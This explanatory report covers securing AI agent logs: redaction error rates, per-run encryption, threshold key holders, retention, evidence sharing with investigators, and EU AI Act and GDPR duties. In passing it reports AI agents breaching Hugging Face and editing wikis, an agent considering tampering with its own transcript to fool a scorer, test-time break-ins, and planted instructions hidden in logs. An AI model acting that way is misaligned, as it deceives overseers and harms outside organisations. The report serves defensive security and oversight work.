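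Metadata can be sensitive too. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts for an agent's actions that only the agent's owner can decrypt, but their unencrypted headers reveal which service signed each receipt. The shop's metadata might reveal that one customer asked for five refunds in a week. The shop should therefore limit metadata to a fixed list of fields that excludes error messages and search queries, which often repeat customers' words.

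Researchers have looked for ways to search encrypted logs directly. *A Practical Framework for Storing and Searching Encrypted Data on Cloud Storage* (2023) describes a scheme by Waters and colleagues in which a server encrypts log entries and someone with a master secret generates the keys for searching them. A key for the word "refund" would find the entries labelled with that word and reveal nothing about the others. But the server chooses the labels when it writes an entry, so an investigator can't search for a phrase that nobody anticipated. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) presents a program that checks encrypted logs for breaches of privacy rules, adding a low to moderate amount of computation. The shop can answer most of the same questions more simply with readable metadata.

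### Removing secrets at the source

The surest way to keep a password out of a transcript is never to give it to the agent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that holds the passwords. The agent writes only a password's name, and the gateway inserts the real value after approving the call.

This doesn't help with secrets that customers type or tools print. In a case reported in *SlotGuard* (2026), an agent listed the programs running on a computer, and one of the commands listed contained a key for an AI service. The key was inside a longer expression, where a scanner that looks for simple lines such as `api_key=...` could easily miss it.

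The harness can find and replace the shop's own passwords and keys by checking all text against a list of them. To find other secrets, it needs software that recognises patterns or judges from context. The shop should run this software on its own machines because, as *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out, a remote detection service receives the text it is meant to protect.

Redaction usually replaces a value with a fixed label. If the same stolen card number appears in 40 tickets, a label such as "[card]" hides the connection between them. The harness can instead calculate a token from the number and a secret key, so the same number always produces the same token. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) uses consistent replacements of this kind. It compares four redaction designs and measures how much harmless business text each removes.

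Available products can miss secrets that an operator might expect them to remove. According to Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, operators of its monitoring service have to turn on redaction of secrets. Even then, it leaves users' messages unchanged by default, so a password in a customer's ticket would stay in the log. The documentation is also inconsistent about whether the software scans text written by the model. Scanlon (2026), in *Introducing Sensitive Data Redaction for Mastra Observability*, describes a filter that is on by default and removes the values of 15 kinds of field, such as "password". A filter that goes by field names would miss a password that a customer writes in the middle of a message.

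The harness should record where it removed something, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the gap for missing data. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a signed statement that the software removed a secret at a particular place, but notes that the statement doesn't show that no secrets remain elsewhere.

### Measured error rates

A detector's recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are real. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) measured both for a small model that marks personal data and secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested detectors on 194 real credentials from the code of 113 companies' web applications. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on artificial records in 25 languages, and scored them separately on highly sensitive data such as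 religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | What it had to find | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Credentials in software code | 96.5% |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in short sentences, after a clue such as "my password is" | 71% |
| Privacy Filter | The same kinds of secret, before the clue | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | The same kinds of secret, with no clue | 36% |
| Claude Opus | Credentials in web applications | 86% |
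| SecretSifter, a pattern scanner | The same credentials | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive personal data | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same data | 74% |
| Privacy Filter | The same data | 57% |
| GLiNER, a small language model | The same data | 42% |
| Presidio, which relies largely on patterns | The same data | 7% |

The same detector can do very well on code but badly on conversation, and support tickets are mostly conversation. Some of these figures need adjusting. A language model helped compile the list of 194 credentials, and this may have favoured Claude Opus. Vats and colleagues counted a finding only if the detector also named the right type of data, but a redaction program would have removed the text even if the type was wrong.

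On code, a quarter of the text that Privacy Filter marked as secret wasn't secret (75% precision). De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can mistake hashes and other random-looking strings for credentials. In an agent's log, such a string may be an order identifier or an attacker's encoded instruction.

Scanners can also miss a credential because of the characters around it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested three scanners on credentials placed in different contexts. Mishra's own scanner found at least 99.8% of them in ten contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Few real credentials end that way, and for one common format the fault would occur about once in 64. When certain characters followed a credential, Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine types it normally detects. Grafana takes its patterns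 from Gitleaks and has edited them by hand, but they may share the fault, so operators should test them with examples from their own logs.

### How much data is at stake

Suppose the shop has grown to 50,000 runs a day, averaging 200 KB each. That makes 10 GB a day, or 300 GB and 1.5 million runs in 30 days. If 2% of those runs (30,000) contain a secret and redaction catches 95% of them, 1,500 runs still expose one.

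The 2% is an assumption, and the real share depends heavily on what the agents do. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, found that users had pasted a credential into a prompt in 1,059 of 230,935 sessions with security agents, or 0.46%. That figure leaves out secrets that tools returned. Khan and K S found text resembling credentials in 16 of their 45 coding sessions, or 36%, though some of those matches may be false. The estimate for the shop changes accordingly:

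| Runs that contain a secret | Share that redaction catches | Runs exposing a secret after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46% | 95% | About 340 |
| 2% | 95% | 1,500 |
| 2% | 71% | 8,700 |
| 36% | 95% | 27,000 |

Exposure can be worse when secrets are repeated. The agents in Khan and K S's sessions repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. If a secret appears in three different forms and redaction has a 95% chance of catching each, it catches all three only 86% of the time (0.95³). The shop would then have about 4,300 exposed runs instead of 1,500. Redaction alone can't protect an archive of this size, so the shop also has to encrypt what remains.

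### Encrypting each run to a public key

In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. If the harness has only the public key, it can keep adding to an archive that it can't read.

Public-key methods are slow for large files, so the harness would combine them with ordinary encryption, as *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network, does with long messages. For each run, the harness creates a random key, encrypts the transcript with it, and then encrypts that key to the public key:

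```
c = Encrypt(k, transcript)
w = PublicEncrypt(P, k)
```

Here k is the run's random key, P is the public key, c is the encrypted transcript and w is the encrypted run key. The harness erases k when the run ends. It should do all this before sending anything to the collector, so the collector, the monitoring vendor and the backups receive only metadata, c and w.

*SecLaaS* (2013), a logging scheme for cloud providers, applies the same idea to network records. The provider encrypts the user, destination and port with a public key belonging to investigating agencies, but leaves the source address and time readable so it can still search the log.

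Encryption doesn't prove who wrote a record, since anyone with P can create one, so the harness has to authenticate its records as well.

### Letting a hash chain survive deletion

To be able to delete a customer's text without breaking the hash chain, the shop stores the text outside it. Each entry in the chain contains the metadata and the hash of the encrypted transcript:

```
m = metadata || H(c)
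```

If the shop later deletes c, an auditor can still recalculate the chain from the remaining entries. This confirms that the run took place and that nobody changed its metadata, but the auditor can no longer check the text. Kodathala's system records each deletion in the chain, so an auditor can tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for people and agents working together, likewise recommends using references, hashes and encrypted stores instead of putting raw content in permanent logs, but acknowledges that it has not fully solved the confidentiality problem.

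The shop should hash the encrypted text because a plain hash of a short value is easy to reverse by guessing. If the log contains the hash of a customer's four-digit code, a thief can hash every code from 0000 to 9999 and find the match in well under a second. Refunds below $1,000 have only 100,000 possible amounts, so a plain hash would not hide the $84.20 either. The encrypted text depends on the random run key, so a thief without that key can't check a guess.

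The shop may want to prove one value without revealing the whole run. *Mandato* (2026) replaces sensitive values in tool calls with hashes, so that the operator can disclose the values later. For short values, the harness should add a salt, which is random data that it hashes together with the value. A 16-byte salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to guess. The harness has to keep the salt in the encrypted transcript, because if the salt were stored beside the hash, the thief would again need only 10,000 tries.

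Once the shop erases the transcript, it loses the salt too, so it can't use the hash to confirm that a message the customer kept is the one the agent received.

### Two people to open a run

The private key can decrypt all the logs, so no single person should have it. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024) divides it into three parts and gives each to a different group. Decryption requires all three parts, and a group releases its part only if enough of its members agree. This allows for members who are ill, on leave, careless, threatened or bribed. But the scheme reconstructs the private key to decrypt the logs, so whoever controls the computer where that happens could copy the key and read the whole archive.

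Threshold decryption avoids this. *Thetacrypt* (2025) defines it as a scheme in which the holders of key shares decrypt a message together, and fewer than a set number of them can't decrypt it. For the shop, each of two holders would use their share to calculate a partial result for one encrypted run key. Combining the results would reveal that run key but never the private key. NIST is standardising methods of this kind.

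The shop has to decide how many people hold shares. If there are two holders, both are needed, and each is unreachable 10% of the time, then 19% of the time the shop can't open a run. With five holders, any two of whom are enough, that falls to about 0.05%, as long as their absences are unrelated. But five people form ten pairs, and any dishonest pair could open runs in secret. The shop could reduce this risk by choosing holders from different departments and having the decryption software alert the other holders to every request.

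Suppose an engineer finds 12 suspicious refunds in the metadata. The engineer submits their identifiers and a reason, two holders separately approve the request, and an isolated machine decrypts those runs. The engineer sees 2.4 MB out of 300 GB, or 0.0008% of the archive. If the 1,500 runs with exposed secrets are spread evenly, the chance that the 12 include at least one of them is about 1.2%. With one password for the whole archive, the engineer could have read all 1,500.

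Many organisations keep a powerful account ready for emergencies. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that this permanent access helps to cause the incidents it is meant to solve. It recommends temporary access instead, which several people must approve and which immediately alerts the security team. Waiting for approval need not delay containment, because an engineer can freeze an agent without reading any transcripts.

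### What secure hardware adds

The holders can keep their shares in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) uses one for tamper-evident logging and assumes that an attacker with full control of the computer can't extract the keys without breaking the device. A second person is still needed, because someone with a stolen login could use the module to decrypt.

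Other hardware protects the recording itself. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes HardLog, which writes logs to an external device that remote attackers can't reach. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) mentions OmniLog, which uses a separate circuit board. The paper also presents its own fast logger, which needs no special hardware. In *HANSARD* (2026), recording programs keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine. The programs also number their entries so that an omission leaves a visible gap.

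If the shop ran its harness in such an environment, the machine's administrators couldn't read transcripts from the harness's memory. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that the environment doesn't by itself restrict what the program sends over the network or writes to disk, and doesn't guarantee that the program stays available. A harness with a faulty redaction rule would leak the same text inside the environment as outside it.

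### Retention periods and erasure

The shop should keep content only as long as it is likely to need it, unless the law requires longer. If 4% of its runs issue refunds, which lead to late disputes, it could use these periods:

| Evidence | Kept for | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata of all runs | One year | 730 GB |
| Content of all runs | 30 days | 300 GB |
| Content of runs that issued a refund | 150 more days | 60 GB |
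| Content under investigation | Until the case closes | 2.4 MB for 12 runs |

The first figure assumes that metadata takes up 20% as much space as content, as in Khan and K S's log. Together, these records need about 1.1 TB, compared with 3.65 TB for a full year of content alone.

Deleting files at the end of each retention period may miss copies in backups or at the vendor. The shop can instead encrypt each day's transcripts with a new key pair and destroy the private key 30 days later, which makes every copy unreadable at once. If the private key is split into five shares and any two can decrypt, the shop has to destroy at least four shares, including any backups of them.

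Some runs need to stay readable after their daily key is destroyed. When the agent calls the refund tool, the harness can also encrypt the run key to a key pair that the shop keeps for 180 days. For an investigation, two holders can open a run and re-encrypt it to a key for that case. If a customer is entitled to have data erased early, the shop deletes the encrypted run keys for that customer's runs. Any backup copies of those keys become useless when the shop destroys the matching private key.

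Erasure can fail if another key still opens the data. If the shop calculates its run keys from a master key, deleting a run key doesn't make the data unreadable, because anyone with the master key can recalculate the run key. Kodathala's system clears the encrypted text when its retention period ends, which the paper calls crypto-erasure. But the system encrypts this text under one master key, so anyone with that key could still read an old backup.

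Search tools can also keep a copy. Many AI systems search text by converting each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that some databases merely hide deleted embeddings, which someone with access to the storage can recover. If the shop builds an index of embeddings from its transcripts, it has to encrypt the index and destroy the keys on the same schedule. The paper's method also produces a signed proof that the key was destroyed, though no proof can rule out an earlier copy.

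### Testing the design

An intruder who takes over the collector gets up to 300 GB of recent encrypted transcripts but can't read them. The intruder can read the metadata, delete records and block new ones. The intruder could also save the transcripts and try to steal the private keys before the shop destroys those keys. Taking over the harness is much more serious, because the harness handles every transcript before encryption. The intruder could then read 10 GB of new text a day until someone noticed.

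A dishonest administrator can't open old runs without a second holder, but may be able to replace the public key in the harness with their own and then read all new runs. The shop can detect a simple replacement by sending a test ticket through the agent every day and asking two holders to open the resulting run. The test would still succeed if the administrator had the harness encrypt each run key to both the original public key and their own, so the shop has to require a second person's approval for changes to the harness. A trusted execution environment can also help, since it can produce signed evidence of which software and configuration it started with.

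If the shop had only one private key, losing it would mean losing all 300 GB. With five shares, the shop can lose three and still decrypt. Daily keys limit the damage further, because losing one day's key makes only 10 GB unreadable. The daily test also reveals a missing or damaged share before investigators need it. A holder who keeps a private backup makes losing a share less likely but may also stop the shop's erasure from working, so the shop should add holders rather than copies.

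The design works least well when someone discovers an incident late. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI's agents had edited public wikis from May onward, but outsiders didn't begin to find the traces until September. If content had been kept for only 30 days, most of the relevant transcripts would have been gone by then. Suppose the shop learns on day 45 that a currency tool was stealing customers' data. The metadata still shows which runs called the tool and when, so the shop knows whom to warn, but it can't tell them what the tool received and may have to assume the worst.

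The shop can recover part of the context by keeping old versions of its instructions and policy pages, which contain no customer data. It could also keep all content for 90 days. That would require 900 GB, and at the same error rates, anyone who broke the encryption would find an exposed secret in each of 4,500 runs.

### Redact at the source or seal everything?

Khan and K S argue for removing sensitive text before storage, because software can't leak a secret it never stored. This protection doesn't depend on how well the shop protects its keys, and it still works if two holders conspire. It also lets the shop use an ordinary monitoring vendor.

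The argument for sealing the full content is that redaction destroys evidence before anyone knows which parts matter. De Bourcy and colleagues, who built a redaction tool, warn that removing too much can take away context that auditors need. An attacker could exploit redaction by writing an instruction that looks like a credential. The model would follow the instruction, and the harness would then delete it from the record.

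Most operators do better to redact a few things at the source and seal the rest. The harness should remove the shop's own passwords and keys, and full payment card numbers, because a thief can use them immediately and an investigator can usually work with a token in their place. It should leave names, addresses and the wording of tickets in the encrypted content, because detectors make the most mistakes on these and the words may explain what the agent did. The shop can use a stricter detector on the copies it makes for dashboards and test sets, and correct any mistakes from the sealed original.

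This arrangement requires several trustworthy key holders and software that reliably replaces and destroys keys. A three-person company may have neither. It would do better to redact heavily and delete transcripts after a week than to build a sealed archive whose only key is on the owner's laptop.

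## Handing evidence to analysts, outside investigators and authorities

An operator eventually has to share part of a sealed archive with other readers, such as a rented language model, an investigator from another organisation, a regulator or a court. Each additional reader can find things the operator missed, but also adds another way the evidence can leak.

### Hugging Face's analysis on its own machines

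Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the July 2026 intrusion by running analysis agents over the entire log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected.

The staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attackers' data and the credentials in the log never left the company.

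The filters may have helped Hugging Face. Sending a log of stolen credentials anywhere is dangerous while some of them might still work. Hugging Face also did not yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, so an operator in its position could have sent the evidence to the company responsible for the attack.

Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the breach, argues in a post for SANS that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider can't replace a model the team has already tested. The shop would need to choose a model, find a machine powerful enough to run it, and test it on the records of a staged incident in which the engineers already know what happened. Those records should include real attack commands, because an open-weight model may also refuse to discuss them. They should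 also include some planted instructions, because a model run in-house can still follow instructions it finds in the records. A shop that can't afford such a machine could sign a contract in advance with an incident-response firm that has one.

Hugging Face's success is a single case, at a company whose business is hosting AI models. It has not published a comparison of GLM-5.2's findings with those of a human analyst, so nobody outside can tell how much the model missed. According to Lee, the log was cluttered with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder). The responders could not tell the test code from real rootkits and rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Although the analysis established a timeline, it was therefore not good enough to decide which machines were safe to keep.

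Some operators may also lose this option. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety filters on hosted models, and a provider can lift those filters for analysts it trusts, as OpenAI later did for METR. That took an agreement between two organisations that already knew each other, and a company attacked at the weekend is unlikely to get one in time.

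### Copies, supervised visits and answered queries

Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the attackers only by comparing their records, and an operator will often need to share evidence with someone outside. There are broadly three ways to do it:

| Arrangement | What the outsider gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send a copy | Time, and a free choice of tools | The copy can leak, and the operator can't take it back |
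| Supervise work on site | Full records without a copy leaving | The operator controls the hours, the tools and the choice of records |
| Answer queries | A result, such as a count or a date | The outsider has to trust the answer and know what to ask |

Even careful recipients make mistakes with copies of evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the rules in force that February. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames even in private conversation, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to work with. Three months later, METR accidentally put some sensitive data from AI models into a database meant only for less sensitive results, and a bug in its public transcript viewer made that database reachable from the internet.

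An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. In an account of its own security incidents, METR (2026) says attackers had probed the same part of the viewer during a wider campaign, but it found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private. METR now keeps its public services on separate infrastructure. An organisation that collects evidence from several AI developers is an attractive target, and a developer that has sent it a copy can do nothing if the organisation stores the file in the wrong place.

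Supervised work on site avoids most of this. At OpenAI, METR's investigators could read complete transcripts and question nine researchers without the transcripts leaving the site. On August 1, however, OpenAI sent the investigators their draft and some supporting material so that they could continue writing elsewhere. The bigger drawback was delay. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set of records that would have let it check whether it had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI replied that assembling them would take substantially longer, and METR continued with what it had. OpenAI granted a later version of the request after its own test confirmed that most of the activity was missing.

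OpenAI also answered some queries without handing over the underlying data. METR asked for the exact times of 20 actions to check its estimates. It had deliberately included ten whose times the transcript already showed, so an invented or careless answer would probably have stood out. Any outsider who depends on an operator's answers can likewise mix in questions whose answers they already know.

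Software can enforce the same separation. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells isolated computing environments, describes a design by the policy organisation Pour Demain for auditing AI models. The auditor runs approved kinds of analysis on a model inside the environment and can confirm that it is the right model. Other controls restrict and monitor what leaves. The design is for testing models, but the shop could let an investigator's program search decrypted transcripts in the same way and release only totals. The shop would have to refuse questions that single people out, such as "How many refunds went to this address?", because even a total could reveal one customer's record.

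How the shop shares evidence should depend on what the recipient needs to find out. If a regulator wants to know how many customers a faulty policy page affected, a count is enough. An investigator who has to find the cause of 12 refunds needs to read the runs behind them, and can do so on the shop's premises once two key holders have released them. The shop should send copies only when someone, such as a court's expert, has to examine the evidence elsewhere. It should encrypt the copies to that person's key, agree on a deletion date, and keep a hash of each file so that either side can later show whether the copy has changed.

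### The terms METR accepted

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, which most affected the excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR included more than 100 verbatim excerpts in its private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR chose the thirty it thought most important and paraphrased others, marking paraphrases with curly brackets and parts it was unsure it had understood with angle brackets. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used its research model. In response to OpenAI's comments on successive drafts, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

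Such limits are reasonable because a competitor could train its own model on a large collection of raw reasoning, or learn from it how OpenAI trained the original. The transcripts also contain working attack methods and the names of companies that never agreed to appear in a report. A developer that expected all this to become public would probably not invite outside investigators. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter called the result limited but much better than having only the company's own account.

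Another commenter in the same discussion praised the investigators but rejected the word "independent" because OpenAI could edit the report, had paid for the computing, and could decline to invite METR next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and a law requiring it if companies would not agree. The comparison is fair on the power to publish, because METR could withdraw its name or report that OpenAI had removed something important, but could not publish the removed material.

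The cap on excerpts also kept readers from seeing an ambiguous passage, the kind they most need to judge for themselves. On July 11, one agent found a way to replace the commands in its own transcript and then considered whether this would fool the scorer. METR thought the agent seemed uncertain. The passage was not among the thirty excerpts, and METR found it too ambiguous to paraphrase without misleading people, so readers have neither the passage nor a summary of it.

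Keeping the full transcripts on site seems justified. Fixing the number of excerpts is harder to defend, because the risk depends on what each passage reveals, and seventy more short passages would hardly help anyone train a model. OpenAI could have judged each excerpt by its content and given a general reason for every removal. It could also have given the private report to a public authority with a duty of confidentiality, so that someone outside the company could compare the two versions.

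### What the model provider still has

If the shop uses a provider's model, some evidence may exist only on the provider's systems, and there is usually little time to request it. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI normally kept inputs and outputs for abuse detection for up to 30 days, unless the law required longer. Some features also store the conversation so that the agent can continue it later, and the customer can retrieve that copy directly. Anthropic also had a 30-day default, but could keep content for up to two years if its systems had flagged a breach of its usage policy.

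Zero data retention has exceptions for legal duties and for misuse, and it may rule out features that depend on stored conversations. For a refund that a customer disputes, the terms make this difference:

| Evidence at the provider | Ordinary terms, day 10 | Ordinary terms, day 45 | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Probably there, but the provider may not release them | Usually gone, unless flagged or under a legal hold | Normally never stored |
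| Conversation saved by a feature the shop uses | The shop can retrieve it | Depends on the feature's settings | Usually none |
| Times, model name and amount of use | Likely | Likely | Likely |

Customers can't count on a provider's abuse-monitoring logs as a backup, so the shop's contract should specify whom to contact after an incident, whether that person can suspend deletion, and which identifiers the provider needs to find a request. A customer who chooses zero retention has to do all the recording itself. This can still be better for privacy because there is one fewer copy, provided the harness saves each context before sending it.

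### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, AI that assesses whether people qualify for credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in some products. The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but a similar agent that decided which customers may pay in instalments might be.

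Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not generally require the full text of every exchange, so for a simple system it could be enough to keep searchable metadata for the full period and content for a shorter one.

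Six months can be too short a time to keep transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of Anthropic's four break-ins during cybersecurity tests happened in January 2026 and that the company did not discover it until August. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months might never have found it. Test records should contain little customer data, so keeping them for longer poses much less of a privacy risk than keeping support tickets for longer.

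Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One wrong refund of $84.20 would not qualify. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a critical-infrastructure failure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

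The provider must also investigate, but may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes "prior to informing the competent authorities". It can still stop a dangerous agent by cutting off its access and freezing it before any clean-up, which preserves the system for evaluation. Changes such as rewriting the agent's instructions or clearing its memory to see whether the fault goes away must wait until the authorities have been informed. The text does not say that the provider needs their permission, so it could lawfully send a notice and make the change soon afterwards. A snapshot taken beforehand would then be the only way to examine the system as it was.

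The dates changed in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the position is:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and log retention for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and log retention for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
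| Reporting serious incidents under Article 73 | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

The last date is uncertain because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is elsewhere in the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* accordingly gives August 2026. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the deal was still provisional, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules due for delay. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the postponed part. A provider can therefore argue strongly that it has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027, though a regulator could disagree.

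Official guidance might settle the matter. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template for consultation in September 2025, but the final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers would be wise to prepare for the deadlines now, because two days is too short to work out who holds the logs. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has issued a template for those reports.

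Many existing systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the new rules generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Operators revise agents often, so they will need to record each change to know whether the exemption still holds.

### Data minimisation and erasure under the GDPR

By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, to delete it when that purpose ends, and in many cases to erase it when the person asks. The 2026 amendments state that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing.

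Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase their data 20 days after contacting the support agent. If the run was uneventful and no law requires the shop to keep the text, the shop should normally delete it. If the run is one of the 12 under investigation, the GDPR lets the shop keep data it needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception covers only the data needed, which would include the refund transcript but probably not the customer's other conversations. It doesn't justify keeping every customer's transcripts in case a dispute arises.

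Until the AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months applies, an operator needs another lawful ground for keeping personal data, such as a legitimate interest in security. It also has to show that its retention period is proportionate. A short period for content and a longer one for metadata is easier to defend than one long period for both. Metadata that identifies a customer only by a token still falls under the GDPR, because the shop can connect the token to the customer.

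The shop also needs a lawful ground for sending a transcript to an outside investigator, and should first remove data about customers who have nothing to do with the incident. If the transcript then leaks, the shop must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

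A court can override an operator's deletion schedule. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

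On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who had no connection with the case. It did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs for them, and OpenAI said it did not cover its Enterprise and Edu services either. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

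OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, after 136 days. It resumed its normal deletions but had to keep the conversations it had already saved under the order. It said only a small legal and security team could access them. Users who had deleted a conversation that summer, expecting it to be gone within a month, had no way to get it erased.

The same order would stop the shop from deleting content for 136 days. At 10 GB a day, that would add 1.36 TB to the 300 GB it normally keeps. If redaction misses a secret in 50 runs a day, as in the earlier example, the number of exposed runs would grow from 1,500 to 8,300. The shop would also have to stop destroying its daily keys. It could limit the damage by re-encrypting the old run keys to a separate key for the lawsuit, with shares held by its lawyers and someone outside the company, so that engineers could no longer open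 those runs.

In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with details that identified users removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but then asked to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample because conversations without their articles were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein ruled for the publishers in January 2026, finding that removing identities and restricting who could see the conversations gave users enough protection.

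OpenAI's search proposal would have answered queries without releasing the data. It failed largely because OpenAI, which held the logs, would have chosen what counted as relevant. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so it included none of the conversations that users deleted in the summer of 2025. A court can't know in advance which records will matter, but it could ask for a random sample of the deletions from the start. Saving one in 100 would have shown whether deleted conversations differed from the rest, while letting the other 99% be deleted.
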